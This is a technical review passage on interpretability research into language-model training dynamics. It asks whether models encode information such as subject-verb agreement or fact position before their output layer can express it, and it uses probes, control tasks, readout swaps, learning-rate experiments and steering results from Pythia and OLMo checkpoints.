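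Critics have since shown that this explanation is incomplete. A metric may improve smoothly because it ignores what matters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of answering 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, which gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two sets of exam questions began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when performance was measured by the probability of the correct answer.

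A jump may also be real but partly random in its timing. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a small Qwen model, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to 80 different random starting points, and trained each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs split into a group that scored near 0% because it hadn't learned the answer format and a group that scored at or above 25%, the level expected from guessing. The runs also split into two groups on the loss, which is a continuous measure. An average over many runs can therefore rise smoothly even though each run either has the skill or doesn't.

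Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same kind of randomness in when abilities appear during pretraining. They used ten versions of each of five small Pythia models, trained from different random starting points. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers by predicting a single token, so answer length can't explain the result. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. The jump came at different times in different versions, and it never happened in some of the smallest models.

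Baherwani and colleagues also found a likely cause of the jump in the attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier positions in the text. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it, which produced most of the improvement. They had picked those heads for their effect on the same prompt, so the result probably overstates how much the heads matter. Still, it suggests that the earlier checkpoint could already produce the right token once it attended to the right words. Its failure therefore seems to come from not gathering the information, rather than from being unable to express an answer it had already encoded.

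A continuous metric can also hide the true shape of the change. When a model chooses between two answers, the probability of the correct one depends on the difference between their logits. If that difference rises steadily from −5 to 5, the probability goes from under 1% to over 99%, but most of that increase, from 12% to 88%, happens in the middle two fifths of the rise. A continuous score can also rise only because the output layer changed, as He and colleagues showed by pairing an early checkpoint's hidden state with a later checkpoint's output layer.

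An onset measured in one run, with one metric and one threshold, is weak evidence that comprehension develops before expression. A gap between the two abilities' onsets is more convincing if it persists when researchers vary the run, the metric and the threshold.

### What a probe can show

Researchers fit a probe to a single property, which already gives the probe an advantage over the output layer, and they have to refit it at every checkpoint. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the same property may lie along different directions at different points in training, so a probe from one checkpoint does worse on another. Part of any lead a probe has over the model's answers may come from this refitting.

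A probe can also succeed when the model has done nothing useful. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that a transformer's hidden states in theory preserve everything in the prompt. The premises of a logic problem determine whether its conclusion follows, so a powerful enough classifier could in principle solve the problem itself, using the hidden states of a model that can't do logic at all. Researchers therefore use simple probes to test how easily the information can be recovered.

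Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, English grammar doesn't help, and a probe can predict them only by memorizing which label goes with which word.

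| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes were equally good at predicting parts of speech, but the neural network was nearly as good at predicting random labels, so its success is much weaker evidence of what ELMo had encoded. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on the random ones selectivity. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

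*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the hidden states came from an untrained model. The control score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, and it could also change between checkpoints. Researchers need to run the control at each checkpoint rather than rely on a score from the end of training.

An untrained model is a useful baseline because its random weights still turn different words into different vectors, so a probe may do well before the model has learned anything. He and colleagues fitted probes at step 0 for this reason, and their evidence for an early gap comes from sentence sets on which the probe started near chance. The Baichuan cognition score also started at chance. Xun's eight checkpoints don't include an untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the near-perfect score at step 1,000 was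 due to training.

Researchers need another baseline for surface features, like the classifier that judged the Qwen3 conclusions without seeing the premises. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends using both a control with random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface features. Keeping related questions on the same side of the data split also helps. He and colleagues generally did this for prompts that shared a noun or a pair of names, so that a probe couldn't score well just by recognizing those words.

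A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe couldn't find the property at the layer and position where researchers looked. The model may encode it elsewhere, or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probing therefore identifies when in training the information became easy to read, and the model may have encoded it earlier.

None of these baselines shows that the model uses the information. In the synthetic experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered properties with high accuracy even when the model didn't need them for its task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses this problem as a reason to doubt causal conclusions from probes. Besides steering, researchers can test for use by removing the information and checking whether performance drops. But Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention can change several things at once and produce the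 expected behavior in an unintended way.

### Does decodable information count as comprehension?

Whether language models comprehend questions before they can answer them depends partly on what comprehension means, and two obvious definitions settle the matter without an experiment. If comprehension only means that the information in a prompt is recoverable in principle, even an untrained model comprehends every prompt it can process, so comprehension trivially comes first. If it means that the information already leads the model to the right answer, then by definition a model can't comprehend a question before it can answer it.

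A workable definition has to fall between these. It could require that a simple probe finds the information in the trained model but not in an untrained one or in surface features, and that the probe still works on new words and phrasings. It could also require that changing the information affects something the model does, even if it doesn't yet affect the answer to the question being tested. Under this definition, the claim that understanding comes before answering could turn out to be true or false.

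Most probing results meet only some of these conditions. Even those that meet all of them may concern only a small part of understanding a sentence, such as whether its subject is singular or plural. When a probe is the only evidence, "available" is a better word for the information than "understood".

### Duplicated checkpoints

These methods assume that each checkpoint is labeled with the correct training step. Before running any experiments, Xun compared file hashes (short codes computed from each file's contents) and found that a widely copied version of Pythia-2.8B had identical weights under different checkpoint labels. According to an outside report that Xun cites, the files were the same from step 0 to step 6,300. They loaded normally, and checking their size would not have revealed the problem. Xun switched to an intact version.

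Researchers who used the faulty files would see no change over the first 4.4% of training. If the repeated weights came from the start of training, abilities that developed at different times in that period would all seem to appear together after it. If the weights came from later, the baseline that was meant to be untrained would be a trained model. The error would matter little with 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, but the faulty copy would be missing the whole period between 0.4% and 1.1% of training, when He and colleagues found that the output layers of the Pythia models they studied reorganize most.

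### Predictions

Testing the stage claim requires one more measurement, because "mainly" is vague. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring how much added information a base model needs, as instructions, examples or changed weights, to reach a given score. If the model has already learned nearly everything it needs, a small addition should be enough. This measurement doesn't separate comprehension from expression, so researchers have to combine it with probes and answers on the same questions. The predictions below assume the baselines described above and a scoring method that a base model can handle.

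| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Order: timing | A probe beats its baselines several checkpoints before the answers beat chance, across runs, metrics and thresholds. | Answers improve first or at the same time, or the order changes with the metric or threshold. |
| Order: use | Changing the encoded information affects other behavior of the model before it can give the answer. | Changing it affects nothing until the answers improve. |
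| Stage: timing | Probe scores are close to their final level by the end of pretraining, while answers make most of their gains in post-training. | Answers make most of their gains in pretraining, or probe scores rise substantially in post-training. |
| Stage: added information | A very small addition brings the base model up to the post-trained model's accuracy. | Matching that accuracy takes a large amount of new information about the subject. |
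| Ceiling: averages | Answers given without written reasoning approach the accuracy of the best probes but don't pass it. | Such answers reliably beat strong probes at every layer. |
| Ceiling: further training | Answers stop improving near the probe score unless that score rises too. | Answers go well past the probe score while it stays the same. |

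## How the output layer learns to express what is encoded

Researchers fit a new probe at every checkpoint, but a model's answers depend on the output layer it has learned so far. Early in pretraining that layer is still nearly random, so a model can output the wrong word even if its hidden states already distinguish the cases. He et al. examined this delay between encoding and expression in the Pythia models, then trained small models whose output layers learned at different speeds.

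### Why a logit changes

A logit is the product of a hidden state and a token's row in the output layer, so it can change between two checkpoints because of either one. If *h* and *w* are the earlier hidden state and row, and Δ marks the change by the later checkpoint, then

change in logit = Δ*h* · *w* + *h* · Δ*w* + Δ*h* · Δ*w*

In the earlier example of "The keys to the cabinet", the hidden state was (2, 1), and training changed the row for "is" from (0.5, 1.5) to (0.5, 0.5). Suppose training also changes the hidden state for this prompt, to (3, 0.5). The logit for "is" then falls from 2.5 to 1.75:

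| Source of the change | Calculation | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state alone | (1, −0.5) · (0.5, 1.5) | −0.25 |
| Row alone | (2, 1) · (0, −1) | −1.00 |
| Interaction | (1, −0.5) · (0, −1) | +0.50 |
| Total | | −0.75 |

The interaction is positive because both changes shrink the second number's contribution, so adding their separate effects counts part of that reduction twice. Someone who looks only at the model's outputs sees the total of −0.75 but can't tell how much came from the hidden state.

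The output layer learns from the same prediction errors as the rest of the network. In plain gradient descent, each training example changes a row by

change in row = learning rate × (target − probability) × hidden state

The target is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. The correct token's row therefore moves toward the hidden state, and the other rows move away from it. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "is" and "are", the model starts from the earlier hidden state and rows, and the text continues with "are". If the hidden state stays fixed, the model comes to prefer "are" after one update at a learning rate of 0.1, or after four at 0.025. Pythia's output layer has about 50,000 rows, and each has to work in every context where its token might appear, so learning takes much longer.

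### Swapping output layers

A readout swap measures the effect of the output layer alone. Researchers save a hidden state from one checkpoint and compute its logits with another checkpoint's output layer. The name comes from He and colleagues, who use "readout" to mean only the output layer. Their grammar tests compare the logit of the correct token with that of one wrong alternative, so guessing scores 50%.

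Swapping output layers between checkpoints can also locate faults. When Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 47,000 were combined with later output layers, the average prediction loss was 2.50 with the layer from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. The hidden states were identical each time, so the published output layer for step 116,000 must be unusual.

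The "keys" result in Pythia-1B came from a swap of this kind, on a hidden state from step 1,000. Across all 320 prompts of that type, switching to the final output layer raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%. This looks like evidence that the hidden states already encoded the information needed to answer correctly and that the output layer was limiting accuracy.

A further check makes that reading doubtful. Applying the same rotation to every hidden state and every output row would leave all the logits unchanged, so two output layers can differ in orientation without differing in what they have learned. To remove such differences, He and colleagues rotated the final output layer to match the one from step 1,000 as closely as possible. Accuracy fell to 56.6%, compared with 80.0% for the model's own output layer. Rescaling the final output layer to match made no difference.

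The gain therefore depends on how the final output layer is oriented relative to the early hidden states, not on the relations among its rows, which a rotation leaves unchanged. The test isn't decisive, since a rotation that fits 50,000 rows on average may disturb the one direction that separates "is" from "are". The "keys" example is one of these 320 prompts and has the same weakness. It shows that the choice of output layer can change an answer, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the output layer caused the delay.

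Swapping output layers between checkpoints gives better evidence for next-word prediction in general. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the output layer from step 1,000 lowered the loss on Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 by 1.50 nats (natural-log units), so the actual next token typically received about 4.5 times as much probability. For hidden states from step 512, the reduction was 0.15 nats. Later output layers still did best after alignment.

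Most of this gain came from languages that are rare in Pythia's training text. In English, which made up only 2.3% of the test tokens, the best swap lowered the loss by about 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512. Applying the step-1,000 output layer to the step-256 hidden states raised the English loss by 0.73 nats. Over 97% of the total gain at step 256 came from the seven languages written in neither the Latin nor the Cyrillic script. Their tokens may have appeared too rarely for their output-layer rows to be trained much by then, but the experiment can't separate this from differences in script or tokenization.

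### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia

Probes are most clearly ahead of outputs in subject-verb agreement. The simple prompts combine 20 nouns, singular and plural, with eight phrases such as "to the cabinet", and the model chooses between "is" and "are". The varied prompts, such as "The judge by the street", use other verbs and more combinations of nouns. The relative-clause prompts put a clause before the verb, as in "The author that admires the senators", followed by "likes" or "like". The last row of the table instead tests the choice between reflexive pronouns, as in "Katherine can't help herself". All figures are percentages, and paired cells give the probe's accuracy before the model's.

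| Model and task | Probe before training | Step 512 | Step 2,000 | Model at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, simple | 60 | 93 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 |
| Pythia-6.9B, varied | 43 | 95 / 49 | 100 / 90 | 97 |
| Pythia-1B, simple | 45 | 97 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 |
| Pythia-1B, relative clauses | 56 | 100 / 22 | 100 / 55 | 79 |
| Pythia-6.9B, reflexives | 60 | 63 / 48 | 85 / 90 | 99 |

At step 512, the probes scored nearly perfectly on agreement, while the model's choices were at chance or worse. For the simple prompts in Pythia-6.9B, probes given only the set of words in the prompt stayed near chance, so the hidden states held more than which words were present. This supports the claim that models encode agreement before they can express it, in two model sizes and several kinds of sentence.

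It is uncertain how long the probe's lead lasted. On the simple and varied prompts, the model's choices had already improved by step 1,000, and Pythia's developers saved no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. The lead therefore appears at only one checkpoint, and a convincing case would need several. The probe had no lead on reflexive pronouns, where it and the model improved together. In a task to identify who receives an object, the probe scored about 92% before the model had any training, so He and colleagues could not attribute the whole early gap there to learning.

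A slow output layer doesn't fully explain the agreement gap either. Of the output layers from other intermediate checkpoints, the best scored only 49% on the simple prompts when applied to Pythia-6.9B's hidden states from step 512. Some of the later output layers worked well with hidden states from their own checkpoints, so the hidden states must have needed to change too.

A probe can use any direction in the hidden state, but the model's choice between "is" and "are" depends only on the hidden state's component along the difference between the output layer's rows for those words. If singular and plural subjects differ only in the hidden state's second number, and the two rows differ only in their first, a probe can separate the subjects perfectly, but the model can't use that distinction to choose the verb. The model starts choosing correctly once training changes the hidden states, the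 rows or both enough to align the two differences.

By step 1,000, Pythia-1B's choices depended on a small set of directions in the hidden state. Removing eight of them took away at most 1% of the hidden state's length but lowered the model's accuracy on simple agreement from 78.1% to 50.0%. He and colleagues selected the directions using a separate half of the prompts, although both halves used the same two answers.

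### When the output layer changes most

To follow the output layer through training, He and colleagues fitted one sparse dictionary to every row of its weights at 32 checkpoints. The dictionary rebuilds each row from a small number of shared directions called features, each of which affects the logits of a group of tokens. Fitting all the checkpoints together showed when each feature grew, faded or rotated. They combined six measures of change into a score that is high only when several kinds of change happen together.

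In the Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through pretraining. As a check for coincidence, the six measures were shifted in time independently of each other and the score was recalculated. Scores as extreme as the real one were rare for the two smaller models (*p* = 0.005) and somewhat less rare for the largest (*p* = 0.04). Twenty of 21 dictionaries fitted to Pythia with different settings or starting points gave the same period.

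OLMo-2-7B's score peaked 1% to 3% of the way through its main pretraining stage, but chance alone would produce such a peak about one time in eight (*p* = 0.12), so this only weakly supports the Pythia result. The comparison of probes with the model's choices covers only Pythia, so it doesn't test whether encoding comes before expression in OLMo-2-7B.

The output layer also begins to group words by meaning in this period. WordNet, a database of English words, sorts them into broad categories such as nouns for animals. Researchers trained probes to identify a token's category from its output row. In Pythia-160M, the probes' typical accuracy rose from 50% before the model was trained to 87% at the end of its training, and all 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000. These results were somewhat inflated because variants of a word, such as "dog" and "Dog", appeared in both the probes' training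 and test data. When all variants of a word were kept in the same set, the final accuracy was 84%, and 34 categories were decodable by step 1,000.

Two other studies found early change with different methods. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compared the distances between word vectors in Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B with human ratings of word similarity. The match approached its final level within 10,000 steps, about 7% of Pythia's training, for both input and output word vectors. This supports an early change but doesn't place it specifically in the first 1% of training.

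Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the output layer changes much faster than the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors. After 20,000 steps of training OLMo-1B, the average similarity between an output row and its random starting value was 0.56, where 1 means the same direction. For the input vectors, it was 0.87.

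Many small models, including Qwen3-0.6B, use a single matrix as both the input embedding and the output layer, so changing the output layer also changes what the first layer receives. When Lopardo and colleagues trained an OLMo-1B of this kind, about 70% of the shared matrix's training signal in the first 1,000 steps came from its use as an output layer. The Pythia and OLMo-2 models in the study of output layers use separate matrices, so the timing observed in them may not apply to Qwen3-0.6B.

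Hidden states also develop in stages. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2026) reports that most of the features it tracked begin to form around the same point in pretraining, while more complex ones appear later. Early in training, a model's answers could therefore improve because of changes in either its hidden states or its output layer.

### Changing the output layer's learning rate

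The released Pythia models can't show what controls the delay, because everything in them changes at once. Even the general learning rate changes, rising gradually over the first 1,430 steps. This warmup ends while the output layer is reorganizing most, so it could have caused the timing.

He and colleagues therefore trained four models with 31 million parameters each. All four started from the same random weights and trained on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Three differed only in the output layer's learning rate, which was normal, a quarter of normal, or four times normal. The fourth had the normal rate but half the warmup.

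These runs used a test based on token frequency rather than agreement. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four classes, from common tokens to rare ones, so that each class made up about a quarter of the text. They used a probe to predict the next token's class from the hidden state. To measure expression, they checked whether the model's most probable token belonged to the correct class.

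| Output layer's learning rate | Typical step at which its features peak | Gap closed by step | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 128 | 2,048 | 3.405 |
| Normal | 64 | 1,024 | 3.381 |
| Four times | 32 | 1,024 | 3.369 |
| Normal, half the warmup | 64 | 1,024 | 3.350 |

The slower the output layer learned, the larger the early gap between the probe and the model. A difference in when the gap closed is visible only for the slowest output layer, partly because there were no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,024 or between 1,024 and 2,048. Halving the warmup reduced the early gap without moving the feature peaks. This fits the same explanation, because a shorter warmup also raises the output layer's early learning rate.

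Swapping output layers between checkpoints gave matching results. In the model with the slow output layer, the loss for hidden states from step 256 was 0.91 nats lower with the output layer from step 512 than with their own. This gain remained after the rotation that removed the gain on agreement in Pythia-1B. In the model with the fast output layer, each checkpoint's hidden states did best with their own output layer.

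This is stronger evidence than a correlation across checkpoints, where two measures can rise together because both depend on how long the model has trained. Here the runs used the same training text in the same order and began from the same weights. Three of them differed by design only in the output layer's learning rate, and the early gap changed in one direction as that rate increased. With one run per setting, chance could explain some of the differences, but it is unlikely to have put the runs in the same order by gap, feature peak and early loss.

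The experiment doesn't isolate the output layer's effect. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, explains that the training signal reaches the hidden states through the output layer. In plain gradient descent, the signal to each hidden state is a sum of output rows, each weighted by the error on its token. Slowing the rows' learning therefore changes this signal and how the hidden states develop. Murugan's experiments changed the signal sent back to the hidden states while leaving the output layer's update intact. A similar design could help separate the output layer's effect from that of the hidden states.

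The output layer's learning rate affected the early loss far more than the final one. After 128 steps, the model with the fast output layer had a loss 1.20 nats below the normal model's and 2.08 nats below the slow one's. By the end, all four models were within 0.06 nats of each other. But the runs stopped while the learning rate was still close to its peak, so the losses could differ after a full training schedule.

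It is also unclear how well the result applies to larger models. The output layer holds about 42% of the parameters in these small models but about 10% in Pythia-1B, so changing its learning rate could matter less in a larger model.

From step 2,048 on, all four models predicted the frequency class more accurately than the probe did, so this probe's accuracy can't serve as an upper limit on what the model can express. Much of the difference is probably because the probe had at most 20,000 examples to learn from, while the output layer had billions.

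### How much of the gap closes during pretraining

On simple agreement, both Pythia models went from chance at step 512 to a perfect score at step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Expression on this task therefore developed almost entirely in pretraining, and very early in it, which contradicts the stage claim. Once the output layer had reorganized, each checkpoint's hidden states worked best with its own output layer or a neighboring one, so the output layer's general lag had also largely disappeared.

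Yan and colleagues could not have seen this early change because they compared Baichuan's output layers only in late pretraining and fine-tuning. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-training disturbs the output layer more than other parts of the network but leaves most of its structure intact. This is consistent with a model that learns to connect hidden states to words mostly during pretraining and adjusts that connection during post-training.

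Some gaps remain at the end of pretraining. Pythia-1B's probe was perfect on the relative-clause prompts, but the model chose the right verb only 79% of the time, and no intermediate output layer closed the gap. When asked which of two numbers was greater, Pythia-6.9B was correct 63% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the probe. This result is less informative because a probe scored 86% on the untrained model, probably because the probe itself learned a value for each number. He and colleagues did not test whether post-training closes either gap.

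All the agreement results also come from choices between two tokens, a much easier task than answering a question. On the relative-clause prompts, the final Pythia-6.9B ranked the correct verb above the wrong one 75% of the time, but the correct verb was never its most probable next word. "The author that admires the senators" can continue in many ways, so this is not a failure of grammar, but it means that a model can express a distinction in these tests without ever writing the correct verb. The stage claim could therefore still hold for answering questions in full, where the model also has to recognize the task and produce a reply in the right form.

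## When encoded information begins to govern answers

At step 512 of training, a probe could detect from Pythia's hidden states whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb did not yet depend on that information. To find out when this changes, researchers have to intervene on the model at several checkpoints and see when the interventions start to affect its answers.

Information is present in a model if a probe can recover it, and the model uses it if changing that information alone would change the output. A probe can recover information from a direction that the output layer ignores, and steering along that direction just before the output layer then leaves the output unchanged. Researchers usually steer at an earlier layer, so the effect also depends on how the remaining layers transform the change.

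A failed push is harder to interpret than a successful one because the model may not use the information, or may use it along another direction, at another layer or at another position in the text. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), how well steering works varies with the concept, the prompt and the layer, and it generally works better where the two groups of hidden states are better separated. A convincing test therefore needs a case where the intervention ought to work, such as a checkpoint that already answers correctly.

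### Steering in Pythia

Xun tracked encoding, answers and steering together in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. All four kinds of task contrast answer formats, and some add misleading cues, a strong expectation of a different answer, or interference from a related pattern.

Probes scored at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 onward, while the largest model's output score rose from 0.524 to 0.909, reaching that level only at the last checkpoint. Xun says output develops later in larger models, but the pattern is uneven. The 2.8-billion-parameter model finished highest, at 0.968, while the 1-billion-parameter model leveled off near 0.71.

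To test whether the models used the information, Xun pushed hidden states along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of equally long pushes in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random average. Chance alone would put about two combinations outside that range. In four of the five exceptions, all within the first 2,000 steps, the effect was in the wrong direction. The fifth exception, in the largest model at step 8,000, was gone by step 16,000. The largest average effect of a standard push was only 0.016 logits, which would move an even choice between two answers from 50% to 50.4%.

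Xun concludes that information becomes readable long before it affects answers. The steering results can't establish this, because steering also failed at the end of training. By then the largest model's output reflected most of the relevant information, so the model must have been using it in some form. Failed steering therefore can't show when the model began to use the information. Steering may have failed because the probe's direction isn't the one the model uses.

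Xun also reports that the hidden states' typical component along the probe's direction grew up to 57 times larger during training. By the end, a standard push changed the answer score by no more than about 0.11% of that component's size. Because the push had a fixed length, this ratio falls as the component grows, even if the model's response to the push stays the same.

Xun's preregistered tests were largely inconclusive. The first examined whether the onset shifts with model size. The estimated slope was +0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to +0.87, which is compatible with a shift in either direction. The second examined whether development has a consistent direction over time. Three model sizes met the criterion and three did not, and about a third of the individual series moved backward.

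Only 11 of the 192 series fit a particular pattern. Encoding came first in all 11, but the pattern's definition already required the milestones to come in the expected order. A replication on two OLMo-2 models showed smaller effects in the same direction and counted as "weak" under a rule set in advance.

The early probe scores may also be weak evidence of comprehension, because the tasks contrast answer formats and a probe might succeed by using simple features of the prompt.

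### Finding the right fact in a list

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, used a task with a clearer internal step. The prompt lists four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", then asks what one of the people eats. The model has to find the fact about that person and then retrieve the food. Zhou's hypothesis is that the hidden state at the end of the question identifies the fact by its position in the list:

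hidden state ≈ part set by the list + part set by the position of the fact

Subtracting the model's state for a question about the first fact from its state for a question about the second removes the part that comes from the list. Averaging this difference over many lists gives a vector that should redirect a question from the first fact to the second. Adding it to the state for the question about Petra should make the model answer "amaranth". In the finished Qwen2.5-7B, these vectors produced the intended answer in 84.1% of cases, compared with 53.9% in a Gemma model and 36.2% in a Llama model. Random vectors of the same length almost never produced it.

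Zhou then repeated the tests on ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, five of which appear below. The third column gives the share of the variation between questions about the same list that the fact's position explains, at the best layer. The last three columns show how often the model gave the target answer after each of three interventions at the same layer: a random push, Zhou's vector, and a swap that inserted the model's own hidden state for the other question.

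| Training tokens | Correct answers | Explained by position | Random push | Zhou's vector | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1.3% | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 17 billion | 24.9% | 29% | 16.0% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| 42 billion | 50.0% | 52% | 14.6% | 25.1% | 31.5% |
| 210 billion | 67.4% | 74% | 9.3% | 50.1% | 56.8% |
| Released model | 92.4% | 71% | 1.8% | 33.1% | 61.8% |

After 17 billion tokens of training, the model named the right food 24.9% of the time, which Zhou treats as guessing among four options, but its hidden states already contained a good deal of information about which fact the question concerned. This looks like strong support for the claim that models understand before they can answer.

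The answers were probably a little better than guessing, though. After a random push, the model named each of the three wrong foods about 16% of the time. If random pushes changed little, it named one of the four foods in about 73% of cases (25% + 3 × 16%), and about a third of those answers were right, compared with a quarter for guessing. At 5 billion tokens, the same calculation gives 27%. The encoding and the first sign of correct answers therefore both seem to have appeared between the same two checkpoints, so it is unclear which came first.

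The swap makes the steering results much easier to interpret than Xun's, because it supplies exactly what the model would have computed for the other question. At 17 billion tokens even the swap had no effect, so the hidden state at that layer and position did not yet determine which food the model named. By 42 billion tokens both the swap and the vector worked better than a random push, but by then the model was answering half of the questions correctly. Neither intervention worked at any checkpoint where the model was still guessing.

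Testing only one layer can also mislead. Between 416 and 839 billion tokens, the swap's success rate fell from 55.9% to 29.7%, while the model's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 86.1%. The model is unlikely to have stopped using the information as its answers improved. Zhou found that the layers where these interventions work shift during training, so a test at one layer can miss information that the model uses at another.

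### Combining parts that the model already has

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracks when in training a model can do the parts of a task and when it can do the whole. Each prompt defines endings in an invented language. In one, "small" adds *-il*, "big" adds *-or*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*. The prompt includes three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model must complete "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending from the most similar example will answer "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so memorizing them doesn't help.

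These are the estimated points at which OLMo-2-7B passed a threshold for each part of the task:

| Ability | Threshold | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the new word | 85% | 11 billion |
| Give the correct first ending by itself | 70% | 76 billion |
| Write combinations shown in the prompt | 50% | 224 billion |
| Give the correct second ending by itself | 70% | 338 billion |
| Rank the missing combination first of four | 25% | 1,464 billion |
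| Write the missing combination | 15% | 3,586 billion |

The model could do each part of the task more than a trillion tokens before it beat chance at choosing the missing combination. A stricter threshold for the whole task can't explain the delay, since the thresholds for the parts were higher.

The order did not hold when Yang and colleagues replaced the endings with short codes. OLMo-2-7B then passed the threshold for writing the missing combination at 131 billion tokens, but did not pass the one for writing combinations shown in the prompt until 815 billion. The different thresholds, 15% and 50%, may account for some of this reversal. But the model's accuracy at choosing the missing code combination also rose above chance at 143 billion tokens, about a tenth of the training it took with endings. How much training the model needs to combine parts therefore depends on their form.

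The researchers also tested which part of the prompt controlled the answer. They blocked the model's attention either to the second ending in the most similar example (*-um*) or to the requested word ("many"), and measured how much this shifted the balance between the correct and copied answers. Blocking the example's ending had the larger effect up to 336 billion tokens, while blocking the requested word had the larger effect from 630 billion. The model didn't beat chance at choosing among all four combinations until about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a fresh set of prompts.

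This is better evidence for the order claim than a probe can give, because the requested word was affecting the model's output well before the model could do the task. But the length of the delay depends on how many options the test includes. At 630 billion tokens, OLMo-2-7B already gave the correct answer slightly more probability, on average, than the copied one. It failed the four-way test because the other two options were also combinations shown in the prompt, and the model still favored shown forms.

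Two other training runs show a delay even when the test compares only the correct and copied answers. In OLMo-3-7B, the requested word had the larger effect by 600 billion training tokens, and by 1.3 trillion the correct answer had become more probable than the copied one. In Comma, a model from a different developer, the figures were 545 and 818 billion. One older OLMo run showed the opposite order, with the requested word gaining lasting control only after accuracy had passed chance. Ten of the 17 runs never reached above-chance accuracy.

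### Is the answer blocked or missing?

A model that prefers the copied answer might have worked out the correct one but be unable to express it because copying is stronger. Yang and colleagues tested this in several ways.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the hidden state at the requested word, such as "many", with the hidden state from a prompt that asked for the other value, such as "one". When the original prompt already showed the form for the newly requested combination, Pythia models wrote that form 59% to 69% of the time. When it didn't, they wrote the correct form at most 8% of the time, compared with 26% to 91% for models that were good at the task. Pythia's hidden states therefore encoded the request, and the request governed the answer when the model only had to find an existing form, but the models mostly couldn't build a new one.

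Suppressing copying did not reveal a finished answer either. While continuing to train SmolLM2-360M, the researchers penalized ten attention heads for attending to the ending of the similar example. Those heads almost stopped attending to it, but the model still never wrote the missing combination. In a separate test on the fully trained Pythia-2.8B, they disrupted 16 heads that copy repeated text. When the model was given the first part of the answer, its rate of choosing the correct second ending rose from 18% to 49%, about what guessing between the two endings that fit would give. It wrote the whole form only 11% of the time, up from 5%.

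Practice with the endings worked much better. The researchers trained SmolLM2-1.7B on a mix of 97% ordinary text and 3% invented-language documents that defined endings and then used them. After 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them from these documents, the model wrote the missing combination on 56% of prompts, and by 1 billion tokens it did so on 99%. In the smaller SmolLM2, documents that never required an unseen combination worked about as well as those that did.

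Yang and colleagues conclude that training has to build the ability to answer rather than remove something that blocks it. The failed attempts to suppress copying support this, but the speed of learning complicates it. When they fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, it beat chance within 20 steps of 32 examples and passed 90% by step 50, after at most 1,600 examples. By the measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose, needing so little extra training suggests that pretraining had left little to learn. Fine-tuning probably did add a missing step, but a small one. The step was also narrow, because practice with invented endings brought no general improvement on other tests of combining instructions.

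### How much of a hidden state the output depends on

Hidden states contain plenty of information that has little influence on the output, and probes can succeed on it. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a hidden state a model needs to make the same prediction. They split the hidden states of seven models into components, rebuilt the states from a weighted selection of those components, and put the rebuilt states back into the models.

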